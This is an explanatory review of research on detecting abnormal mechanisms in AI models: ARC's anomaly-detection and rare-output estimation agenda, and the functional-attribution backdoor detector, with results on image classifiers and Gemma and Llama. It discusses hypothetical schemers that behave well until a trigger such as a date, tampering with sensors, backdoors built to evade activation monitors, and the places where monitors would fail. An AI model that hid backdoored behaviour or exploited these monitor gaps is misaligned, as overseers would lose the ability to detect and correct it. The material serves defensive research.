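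Xu illustrates this with five levers that each cost $1 to use. The first three together build a wall that stops the thief, and the fourth and fifth each switch on one of the two sensors. Tampering costs $2 and protecting the diamond costs $3, so a search for the cheapest way to switch on both sensors chooses tampering. Each sensor is then on because of a different lever, so their agreement is a coincidence. Coincidences contributed very little to the training behaviour, so the test can drop this one and raise an alarm. With the wall, both sensors are on because the diamond is there. This link explained nearly all the agreement in training, so the test can't drop it and doesn't raise an alarm.

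Filan pointed out that two acts of tampering can share a cause, the AI's intention to do both, which would explain why the sensors agree. Xu replied that an explanation has to include how the action worked, and that the AI still had to manipulate each sensor separately. Xu was not sure how accurate this answer would prove to be.

David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, doubts that any such boundary will hold. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, he imagines a thief who sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond, and an AI that shoots them down with its own swarm so that the diamond falls back into place. It is hard to see why a monitor should count this as the usual reason but count camera tampering as a new one. Matolcsi expects false alarms even when a thief brings a slightly different drill, while others at ARC expected them only for more outlandish events. Neither side can show that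 it is right without an algorithm to test.

According to Matolcsi, ARC's answer is that tampering is fragile. If the AI carried out only half of a tampering plan, one camera might show a diamond and another an empty vault. With only half of an honest plan, the thief might take the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. A monitor could therefore remove parts of a plan and check whether the predicted pictures start to contradict each other.

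Matolcsi considers this a clever idea but sees several weaknesses. A plan with 100 actions has about 10^30 possible subsets, although an efficient search might avoid checking them all. An AI could also hire people to do the tampering. Removing part of that plan might mean nobody gets hired, which leaves the pictures consistent. The check can also flag an honest AI. If a thief attacks every camera and the AI defends them all, removing half its actions leaves half the cameras showing false pictures. ARC acknowledges this last weakness and had no solution when Matolcsi wrote.

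Jacob Hilton of ARC, replying to Matolcsi's companion post, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, named false alarms as one of the most serious objections, but thought a formal method for explaining networks would probably be useful even if this application failed.

### Schemers that act for the usual reason

ARC also hopes to detect a model that behaves well in training only because it is waiting for a chance to seize power. Matolcsi objects that such a model may betray its developers for the same reason it cooperated earlier, which is that it does whatever best serves its long-term aims. A monitor that defined "the usual reason" broadly enough to include this would miss the betrayal, but a narrow definition would cause many false alarms. The training data may also contain small acts of subversion that nobody noticed.

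Filan had raised a similar problem with an AI that plans every day to behave well until day 50 and then take over. Xu answered that any explanation of its good behaviour in training must include the check "is it before day 50?" always returning true. On day 50 the check returns false, so the explanation no longer applies. The definition is therefore narrow enough to catch the betrayal, but Xu conceded that it could also flag a harmless model the first time it sees the date 2024.

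Xu considers it acceptable for a monitor to flag everything new if its inputs keep coming from the same source. Xu argues that after a million clean examples, something new should appear in only about one in a million cases. This is roughly true for a single rare mechanism, but not for many. If a million mechanisms are equally common and each case uses one, a million examples miss about 37% of them, so the monitor would flag 37% of new cases. Ten million examples would reduce this to about 0.005%. Monitoring a model that relies on a very large number of rare mechanisms therefore requires far more trusted data than Xu's estimate suggests.

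### No working algorithm

The lack of any algorithm worries Matolcsi more than the individual objections do. ARC has studied an easier problem in which "abnormal" has a clear meaning. A slow, trusted model and a fast, untrusted one do the same task, and the monitor has to detect when they disagree without running the slow model. Matolcsi thinks even this looks hopeless in the worst case. If the fast model is a chess network and the slow one searches every possible continuation, their internal steps may have nothing in common that would explain why they usually choose the same move.

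ARC's own researchers also say the idea is far from working. In 2023, Xu thought the most likely outcome was that it would not work at all. Winer wrote in 2026 that nobody had turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture and ARC had mostly put it "on the back burner". Some of Winer's colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC's current plan lists mechanistic anomaly detection as optional.

Some facts about text have no deeper explanation within a model, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack", so an explanation has to accept them as basic. Matolcsi asked what would stop it from also accepting "the model behaves nicely" as a basic fact, since deception could then go undetected. In a 2026 reply, Christiano said that ARC now wants to explain everything a network computes and to accept basic facts only about the data it receives. The method would favor simple facts about the data, and "the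 model always behaves nicely" would not qualify because it is about as complicated as the model itself. Christiano acknowledged that separating facts about the data from facts about the computation still needs work.

Even a perfect explanation might not be enough, because two different reasons may be impossible to tell apart in a reasonable amount of time. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explores this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test n, we choose a number a below n and check whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Primes pass for every a. Nearly all composite numbers fail for some a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every a.

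The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes the Fermat primality test because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor of 561, all happen to divide 560. A number can therefore pass the test either because it is prime or because its factors happen to fit this pattern.

A stronger test can separate them. If n is prime, 1 and n − 1 are the only positive whole numbers below n whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Dividing 2^140 by 561 leaves a remainder of 67, and 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, so 561 is not prime. But there is no obvious way to get from the Fermat test to the stronger one automatically, and mathematicians found such tests only in the 1970s.

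ARC knew of no two clearly different reasons that were impossible to distinguish efficiently, but the post gives only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "different mechanisms can always be distinguished" is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If no efficient method exists for a given pair of reasons, other ways of inspecting the model would fail too.

### Predicting rare outputs

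Since 2025, ARC has focused on predicting a network's average behaviour from its weights. The usual method is to run the network on random inputs and count the results, which works badly for rare events. If an AI causes a catastrophe on one input in a billion, a million test runs will probably miss it. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) explains that such failures still matter because they can become much more common when the inputs change.

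ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how knowing a model's structure can help. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is 10^−18, so we would need about 10^18 runs to observe the catastrophe directly. But we can estimate the three probabilities from about 3 million runs and multiply them to estimate the risk without ever observing the catastrophe.

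Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the conditions are independent. In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi imagines three properties of a prompt that each appear in 2 of 10,000 samples. If they are independent, all three occur together about 8 times in a trillion. If they always occur together, the probability is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. ARC usually replies that an estimate only has to reflect what the model itself has learned about such correlations. After working at ARC for more than a year, Matolcsi could not say exactly what that means.

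Hilton applies the same approach to a model that behaves well until it believes the year is 2032. Testers may struggle to write fake news articles that convince it. Instead, they could randomise details such as the president's name, so that a few of the many possible articles would be convincing. An algorithm that reads the weights might then find that three neurons check different details and that the model behaves harmfully when all three are active. Developers could train the model to lower the estimated risk without finding an article that triggers the harmful behaviour.

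ARC's guiding conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a suitable algorithm can always estimate a network's average output at least as well as random sampling. Sampling with N runs of the network has an average squared error equal to the output's variance divided by N, and ARC wants an algorithm whose error is no larger and which takes no longer. The algorithm may use an explanation of the network's structure that is about as long as the list of weights. It must also be "mechanistic", a term that has no formal definition but roughly means that the algorithm may not assume untested inputs behave like tested ones.

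Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and we try 100 of them and get an output of 1 each time. Sampling gives an estimated average output of 1. A mechanistic algorithm that starts from an expected average of 0, with no explanation for the results, gives about 100 in a million, or 0.0001. It may give 1 only once there is an explanation of why the other inputs should also produce 1. Good behavior in every test would therefore not be enough for such an algorithm to predict that a model will behave well on other inputs.

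Hilton reports experiments on language models with one to four layers and roughly a million parameters. The task was to estimate how often a model would choose a particular rare token as its most likely next word. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model.

ARC's best method based on the model's internals split each final activation into two parts and assumed the parts were independent. It could then combine every first part with every second part, turning 100,000 real activations into 10 billion artificial ones, which included rare combinations of ordinary parts that the original sample lacked. The method did better than simple sampling but worse than importance sampling, which tests inputs chosen to make the rare token more likely and then corrects for that choice. A simpler method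 that fitted a bell curve did badly because the curve described typical values well but extreme ones poorly.

### Results on random networks

ARC then turned to simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate weighted sums with a simple nonlinear step such as ReLU. The weights are random, as they are before training. The paper's algorithm estimates the network's average output without running it on any input. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates each layer's averages, variances and correlations from those of the previous layer. It also tracks some higher-order statistics, which describe departures from a bell curve.

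ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm whose theoretical advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the number of units per layer, when the depth is fixed and the required accuracy is high enough. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It often took longer to run, however, because ARC had not optimised the code.

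The advantage was greater for rare outputs. With about as much computation as N sample runs, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. N sample runs would usually produce no such event.

Random weights make the problem much easier. Each unit adds up many small, nearly independent contributions, so its input roughly follows a bell curve and the algorithm only has to track a few corrections. Training can create particular combinations of units that matter a lot, and the present algorithm would miss them. ARC hopes to capture these structures by following training and recording each one as it forms. After training, they may be impossible to find efficiently, since cryptographic methods can hide how a program works from anyone who sees only the finished code.

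ARC has made partial progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second layer is trained. Networks in which every layer is trained remain very hard to explain, even tiny ones. According to *AlgZoo*, 4o4 AI's summary of another ARC project, the largest trained network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, while Llama-3-8B has about 8 billion.

A monitor also has to judge one input at a time, whereas these estimates describe how often something happens across many inputs. Rare-output estimation could still make a model safer before release, although Matolcsi points to triggers that it might miss. For example, an AI could wait to see the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The probability of those factors appearing in any set of test inputs that developers could describe is close to zero, so the estimated risk would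 be too small to guide training. ARC also acknowledges this problem.

Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that nobody can yet use the workings of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, to predict how often it will solve simple, randomly generated maths problems. ARC is betting that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, but Christiano thinks the chance that this is true is less than 50%. Christiano also thinks that if the programme is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

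## Can a monitor work without reading activation patterns?

If two outputs depend on the same mechanism inside a model, a change to that mechanism's weights should affect both. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), Keenan, Leckie and Erfani use this idea to build a detector that doesn't look for patterns in activations. They make many small changes to a model's weights and check whether its performance on a new input rises and falls with its performance on trusted inputs. This method is much cruder than the explanations ARC hopes to find, but it addresses the same problem and already runs on real models.

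For example, an image classifier can label a photo "airplane" either because it recognises wings or because a backdoor responds to a small checkerboard pattern. The two mechanisms produce the same label but should depend on different weights.

### Comparing losses under changed weights

The method needs a trusted set, meaning inputs that the model handles normally. For each trusted input and each new one, the detector records the model's original answer, then measures the probability that changed versions of the model give that answer. It expresses this as a loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. Since the detector uses the model's own answer, it doesn't need the correct one.

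To produce the changed versions, the method takes a long series of small steps from the trained weights. Each step combines a random change, a pull towards weights that do well on trusted inputs, and a pull back towards the original weights. In theory, the series visits weights w with a probability proportional to

exp(−β L(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²).

Here w\* is the trained weights, L(w) is the total loss on trusted inputs, and β and γ set the strength of the two pulls. The inputs used to compute L(w) are separate from those used for comparison, so the comparison inputs don't affect how the weights change.

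The next table shows invented losses for four versions of a model.

| Version of the model | Trusted photo | New clean photo | New photo with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Correlation with the trusted photo | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |

In practice, the researchers used 1,000 to 2,000 versions. In the simplest form, the score of a new input x is its average correlation with the n trusted inputs z₁ to zₙ:

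score(x) = (1/n) Σ Corr[ℓ(z_i; w), ℓ(x; w)],

where ℓ is the loss and the correlation runs over the sampled weights w. A low score raises the alarm.

Keenan and colleagues use correlation instead of covariance because the losses of abnormal inputs tend to fluctuate more, and these fluctuations can dominate a covariance. For image classifiers, they also average the correlations within each class of trusted images and keep the highest average, since a clean photo of an airplane only needs to match other airplane photos. Another version uses a correlation measure that also falls when two losses differ in average size or variability.

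### Influence between inputs

The score is based on influence functions, which estimate how much a model's behaviour on one input would change if a training example were given slightly more weight. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021) describes influence as how much one more training step on one input changes the output for another.

The classical formula for the influence of example z on a quantity φ, such as the loss on another input, is −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z). Here ∇ is the gradient, which lists how quickly a quantity changes as each weight changes, and H is a matrix of the training loss's curvatures. For a model with 8 billion weights, H has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. It also usually has no inverse, because some changes to the weights leave the loss the same.

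*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the Hessian matrix by sampling weights near the trained ones. If example z counts slightly more, weights that give it a low loss become more probable. If those weights also tend to give a low φ, the average φ falls. The influence is therefore −Cov[ℓ(z; w), φ(w)], and estimating it requires only a record of the losses at the sampled weights.

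These covariances seem to reflect more than surface similarity. In a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, Kreer and colleagues found that the losses on "She" and the French "elle" were strongly correlated, as were those on "3" and "three". They also warn that sampling from the intended distribution is hard in a neural network, and that nobody has a rigorous way to choose β and γ.

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, tested whether the covariance separates mechanisms. They trained a small transformer to do modular addition and modular division, giving each task its own vocabulary to encourage separate mechanisms. Across 10,000 inputs, the covariances between tasks were close to zero, while those within a task were much larger. They proved that the covariance is exactly zero if the two tasks depend on separate weights, but they didn't know whether their network met that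 condition. They also consider the condition somewhat unrealistic for real models, where mechanisms share weights.

### Why a hidden mechanism should stand apart

A backdoor that spoiled a model's ordinary answers would show up in standard tests. A hidden backdoor should therefore depend on flat directions, which are ways of changing the weights that barely affect the loss on normal inputs. Normal behaviour depends mainly on sharp directions, along which that loss rises quickly.

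If the loss surface near the trained weights is roughly a bowl, the covariance between two inputs' losses is approximately

Σ g_k g′_k / (βλ_k + γ).

The sum runs over perpendicular directions in weight space. Along direction k, λ_k is the curvature of the trusted loss, and g_k and g′_k are the rates at which the two inputs' losses change. A direction contributes only if moving along it changes both inputs' losses. Flat directions have a small λ_k, so they count for more.

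Suppose β and γ are both 1, and there is one sharp direction with curvature 9 and one flat direction with curvature 0. A trusted input has the gradient (1, 0), and a triggered input has the gradient (0.3, 1). The cosine similarity of the gradients is 0.29, but the correlation between the losses is only 0.09. The sampled weights vary much more along the flat direction, so most of the variation in the triggered input's loss is unrelated to the trusted input's loss.

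Keenan and colleagues checked this account in a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate all the curvatures. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared gradient for clean inputs, but it took 1,605 to reach 90% for triggered inputs. The researchers had trained the network before adding the backdoor, so they could also isolate the weight changes that created it. Those changes lay mostly in flat directions.

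However, given how the gradients were distributed, the theory predicts that clean inputs correlate with trusted ones only about 7% more strongly than triggered inputs do. This calculation assumes that the gradients of any two inputs have the same sign in every direction. In fact, the signs matched those of trusted inputs less often for triggered inputs than for clean ones, so the real gap should be wider. The researchers describe the theory as geometric intuition because real networks violate the bowl assumption, and they have not checked it in a large model.

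Flat directions also contain useful abilities. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed the flattest directions from three layers of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The share of memorised passages it could recite exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, but other abilities also declined.

| Ability | Performance left after the removal |
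|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |

In one word problem, the edited model used the same reasoning steps as before but calculated 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. It retained most common facts, such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy on the least common kind, the names of companies' chief executives, fell by 78%. A detector based on flat directions may therefore flag harmless arithmetic or rare facts if the trusted set contains no similar examples.

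### When every mechanism is ordinary

The theory assumes that an abnormal output depends on weights that the model hardly uses on trusted inputs. An effect produced by many ordinary mechanisms may not meet this condition, and Keenan and colleagues don't test such a case directly.

A simple model suggests that the result would depend on how the detector combines the correlations. Suppose there are ten classes of trusted images, each with 20 mechanisms of its own. The mechanisms have separate weights and contribute equally to the variation in the loss. An ordinary new image uses the 20 mechanisms of its class, while a spread case uses all 200. The spread case shares 20 mechanisms with every trusted image, so its correlation with each is 20/√(20 × 200), or about 0.32.

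| New input | Average over all trusted images | Highest class average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 0.10 | 1 |
| Spread case using all 200 mechanisms | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Backdoor with its own weights | 0 | 0 |

The plain average makes the spread case look more normal than an ordinary image. The highest class average reveals the spread case, which doesn't match any one class well. Keenan and colleagues use the plain average for language models, whose inputs don't divide clearly into classes. The spread case would be easier to detect if the combination also activated weights of its own, such as those of a unit that responds only when many of the mechanisms are active together.

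The closest evidence comes from adversarial examples, in which many small pixel changes together alter a classifier's answer. On a classifier without a backdoor, the method detected them with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98 for two strong attacks and 0.88 to 0.89 for two others, including the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues.

These results show that the method can detect an effect spread over many pixels, but the effect might be concentrated in a few mechanisms by the time it reaches the later layers. The researchers used a version of the method that compares test images with one another as well as with trusted ones, so the figures don't measure how well it would work on a single image.

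### Results on backdoored image classifiers

The main image tests used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers with published results for many defences. The researchers measured success with the Defense Effectiveness Rating:

(fall in the attack's success rate − fall in ordinary accuracy + 1) / 2.

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that stops every attack without losing accuracy scores close to 1 if the attack nearly always worked without the defence. The table shows averages for classifiers whose training data contained 5% poisoned images. The single-image column is for the version that also penalises differences in the size of the losses.

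| Images | Best earlier defence | Functional attribution, one image at a time | Functional attribution, whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Traffic signs | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| All 25 combinations of images and attack | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The new method's overall advantage of about 0.1 is over STRIP, the earlier defence with the best average score, which mixes each image with others and checks how the prediction changes. The advantage shrinks to between 0.01 and 0.05 against the best earlier defence for each set of images. The new method's strength is therefore its consistency, whereas one earlier defence scored anywhere from 0.12 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack.

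Against one attack on Tiny ImageNet, however, two of the method's three single-image versions scored 0.50, no better than doing nothing, and the third scored 0.77. The researchers chose the threshold that gave each detector its best score, which an engineer couldn't do without examples of the attack. The batch results depend on triggered images resembling one another, and nearly half of the test images contained the trigger, a far larger share than in ordinary traffic.

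Results were much worse when only 0.1% of the training images were poisoned. The best single-image version averaged 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best earlier defence, and the batch version reached 0.70. The rating method could explain part of the drop, because even a perfect defence scores only 0.65 if the backdoor works just 30% of the time to begin with.

The method also responds to images that are merely unfamiliar. In a standard CIFAR-10 test, a single-image version detected unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.87 when they resembled the training data and 0.90 when they were very different. A simple nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.91 and 0.93. Harmless novelty would therefore cause false alarms, as it does for activation-based anomaly detectors.

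### Results on backdoored language models

For language models, the researchers trained Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) to reply with a fixed hostile sentence whenever a trigger was present. The simple trigger was a tag in the prompt. The contextual trigger was a short biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. Another Gemma model had a backdoor designed to be hard to detect in its activations.

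The researchers compared their method with four activation-based detectors: the Mahalanobis distance, its length-normalised version, a nearest-neighbour method that uses several layers, and an autoencoder. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model and trigger | Activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, simple, 1,024 training examples | 0.54–0.83 | 1.00 |
| Gemma, simple, 4,096 training examples | 0.94–0.97 | 1.00 |
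| Llama, simple, 1,024 training examples | 0.46–0.83 | 0.99 |
| Llama, simple, 4,096 training examples | 0.83–0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma, contextual | 0.45–0.76 | 0.98 |
| Gemma, hidden backdoor | 0.37–0.91 | 1.00 |

Activation-based detectors did well when the model had thoroughly learned a simple trigger. The new method's advantage is clearest on the contextual trigger, where the usual detectors ranged from little better than guessing to moderately good, even though that model hadn't been trained to hide anything. The model with the hidden backdoor was trained to evade activation monitors, so the last row doesn't show whether a model could also learn to evade functional attribution.

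The tests were easier than real monitoring because every triggered reply was the same hostile sentence, while normal replies were varied and helpful. A simple text filter could have caught the triggered replies. The detector measures the loss on the reply, so it may partly be detecting the unusual reply rather than an unusual mechanism. The scores also exclude prompts on which the backdoor failed. For Llama after 1,024 training examples, it failed on about half of the triggered prompts.

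The image tests don't have this problem, because a triggered image can receive the same label as a clean one. For language models, the closest equivalent is a test with the "quirky" arithmetic models, where both Alice and Bob answer only "True" or "False". The batch version separated the two characters perfectly. But this was the original, easier test with one name of each kind, and its questions were no harder than the trusted ones.

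### Cost and trusted data

The method is slow because each changed version of the model has to process every input again. On one H100 graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per example for Gemma and 26 for Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors on Gemma. Checking a million Llama replies would take one H100 about 300 days. For image classifiers, using 250 weight samples instead of 2,000 worked almost as well and cut the time from 120 to about 15 milliseconds per image.

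The sampled weights don't depend on the new input, so an operator could save and reuse them. However, 1,000 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model would take up about 16 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. The monitor also has to wait for the reply before measuring the loss on it.

With a comparison set of only 50 trusted images, the version that uses classes reached an AUROC of 0.99 against one CIFAR-10 backdoor. The method needs further trusted examples to guide the weight changes, and the researchers used 2,500 for CIFAR-10 and 4,096 for the language models. Someone must establish that the model handled all of these trusted examples for normal reasons, which is harder than checking that its answers were correct.

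The monitor still works when some of the comparison images are contaminated. When 5% of them contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for the plain average and from 1.00 to 0.88 for the version that uses classes. Contamination with a different trigger had almost no effect, because those images depended on another mechanism.

Because functional attribution is slow, Keenan and colleagues recommend using it alongside activation monitors. They suggest that a fast monitor with a low threshold pass suspicious cases to functional attribution for confirmation. If the monitor passed on 5% of Llama's traffic, these checks would add an average of 1.3 seconds per reply.

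This arrangement reduces false alarms but cannot catch cases that the first monitor misses. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.55 on the contextual trigger. If the scores of normal and triggered prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of normal prompts for the second monitor would flag only about 7% of triggered ones. The best activation-based detector, with an AUROC of 0.76, would flag about 26%. The combined system would therefore miss most of the cases in which functional attribution has the greatest advantage. Also running functional attribution on a random sample of traffic would give every case some chance of being checked.

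The researchers have not yet measured how much the method's errors overlap with those of activation monitors. In related work by Johnston and colleagues, the performance of one detector that used their attribution features correlated at 0.60 with that of a Mahalanobis detector on activations, across tasks and layers. The attribution detector sometimes worked modestly when the activation detector was no better than chance, and the reverse was much rarer. Still, simply combining the two kinds of information did not improve performance.

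### Other detectors based on weights, gradients or outputs

No one seems to have independently replicated functional attribution yet, but two earlier detectors also find related signs of backdoors by changing a model's weights. *IBD-PSC* (2024) scales up some of an image classifier's parameters and finds that the classifier's confidence changes less on triggered images than on clean ones. *CLIBE* (2024) finds that language models with backdoors are more sensitive to specially chosen weight changes than clean models are. Keenan and colleagues likewise found that random weight changes raised the loss more on triggered inputs. Whether a backdoor looks robust or fragile may therefore depend on how the weights change.

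To find poisoned examples before a model trains on them, *GradSentry* (2026) measures how evenly each example's gradient is spread over its main directions. Poisoned examples have more evenly spread gradients than clean ones, which resembles the pattern in Keenan and colleagues' digit classifier. Because the method needs the training data, it can't help someone who has only the finished model.

Other methods check a whole model before anyone uses it. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) examines adapters, which are small sets of weight changes that people share to customise a model. In tests with Llama, Qwen and Gemma, it separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly without running the models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) did the same on a small Qwen model using simple measures of the size of the weight changes. *BackFlush* (2026)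 teaches a model a new, artificial backdoor and compares it with a clean model. Unusually fast learning suggests that the model already has a backdoor. None of these methods can detect whether a particular reply had an abnormal cause.

*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect backdoors in individual replies with almost no overhead. Many services speed up a large model by having a small one propose the next tokens, which the large model then checks. A backdoor trigger that changes only the large model's behaviour should make the two disagree more often. The paper reports reliable detection across several kinds of backdoor and model, and shows that an attacker who suppresses this signal must also weaken the backdoor. But if the large model writes its usual text for an abnormal reason, the small model's proposals should still match, so this method would miss the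 problem.
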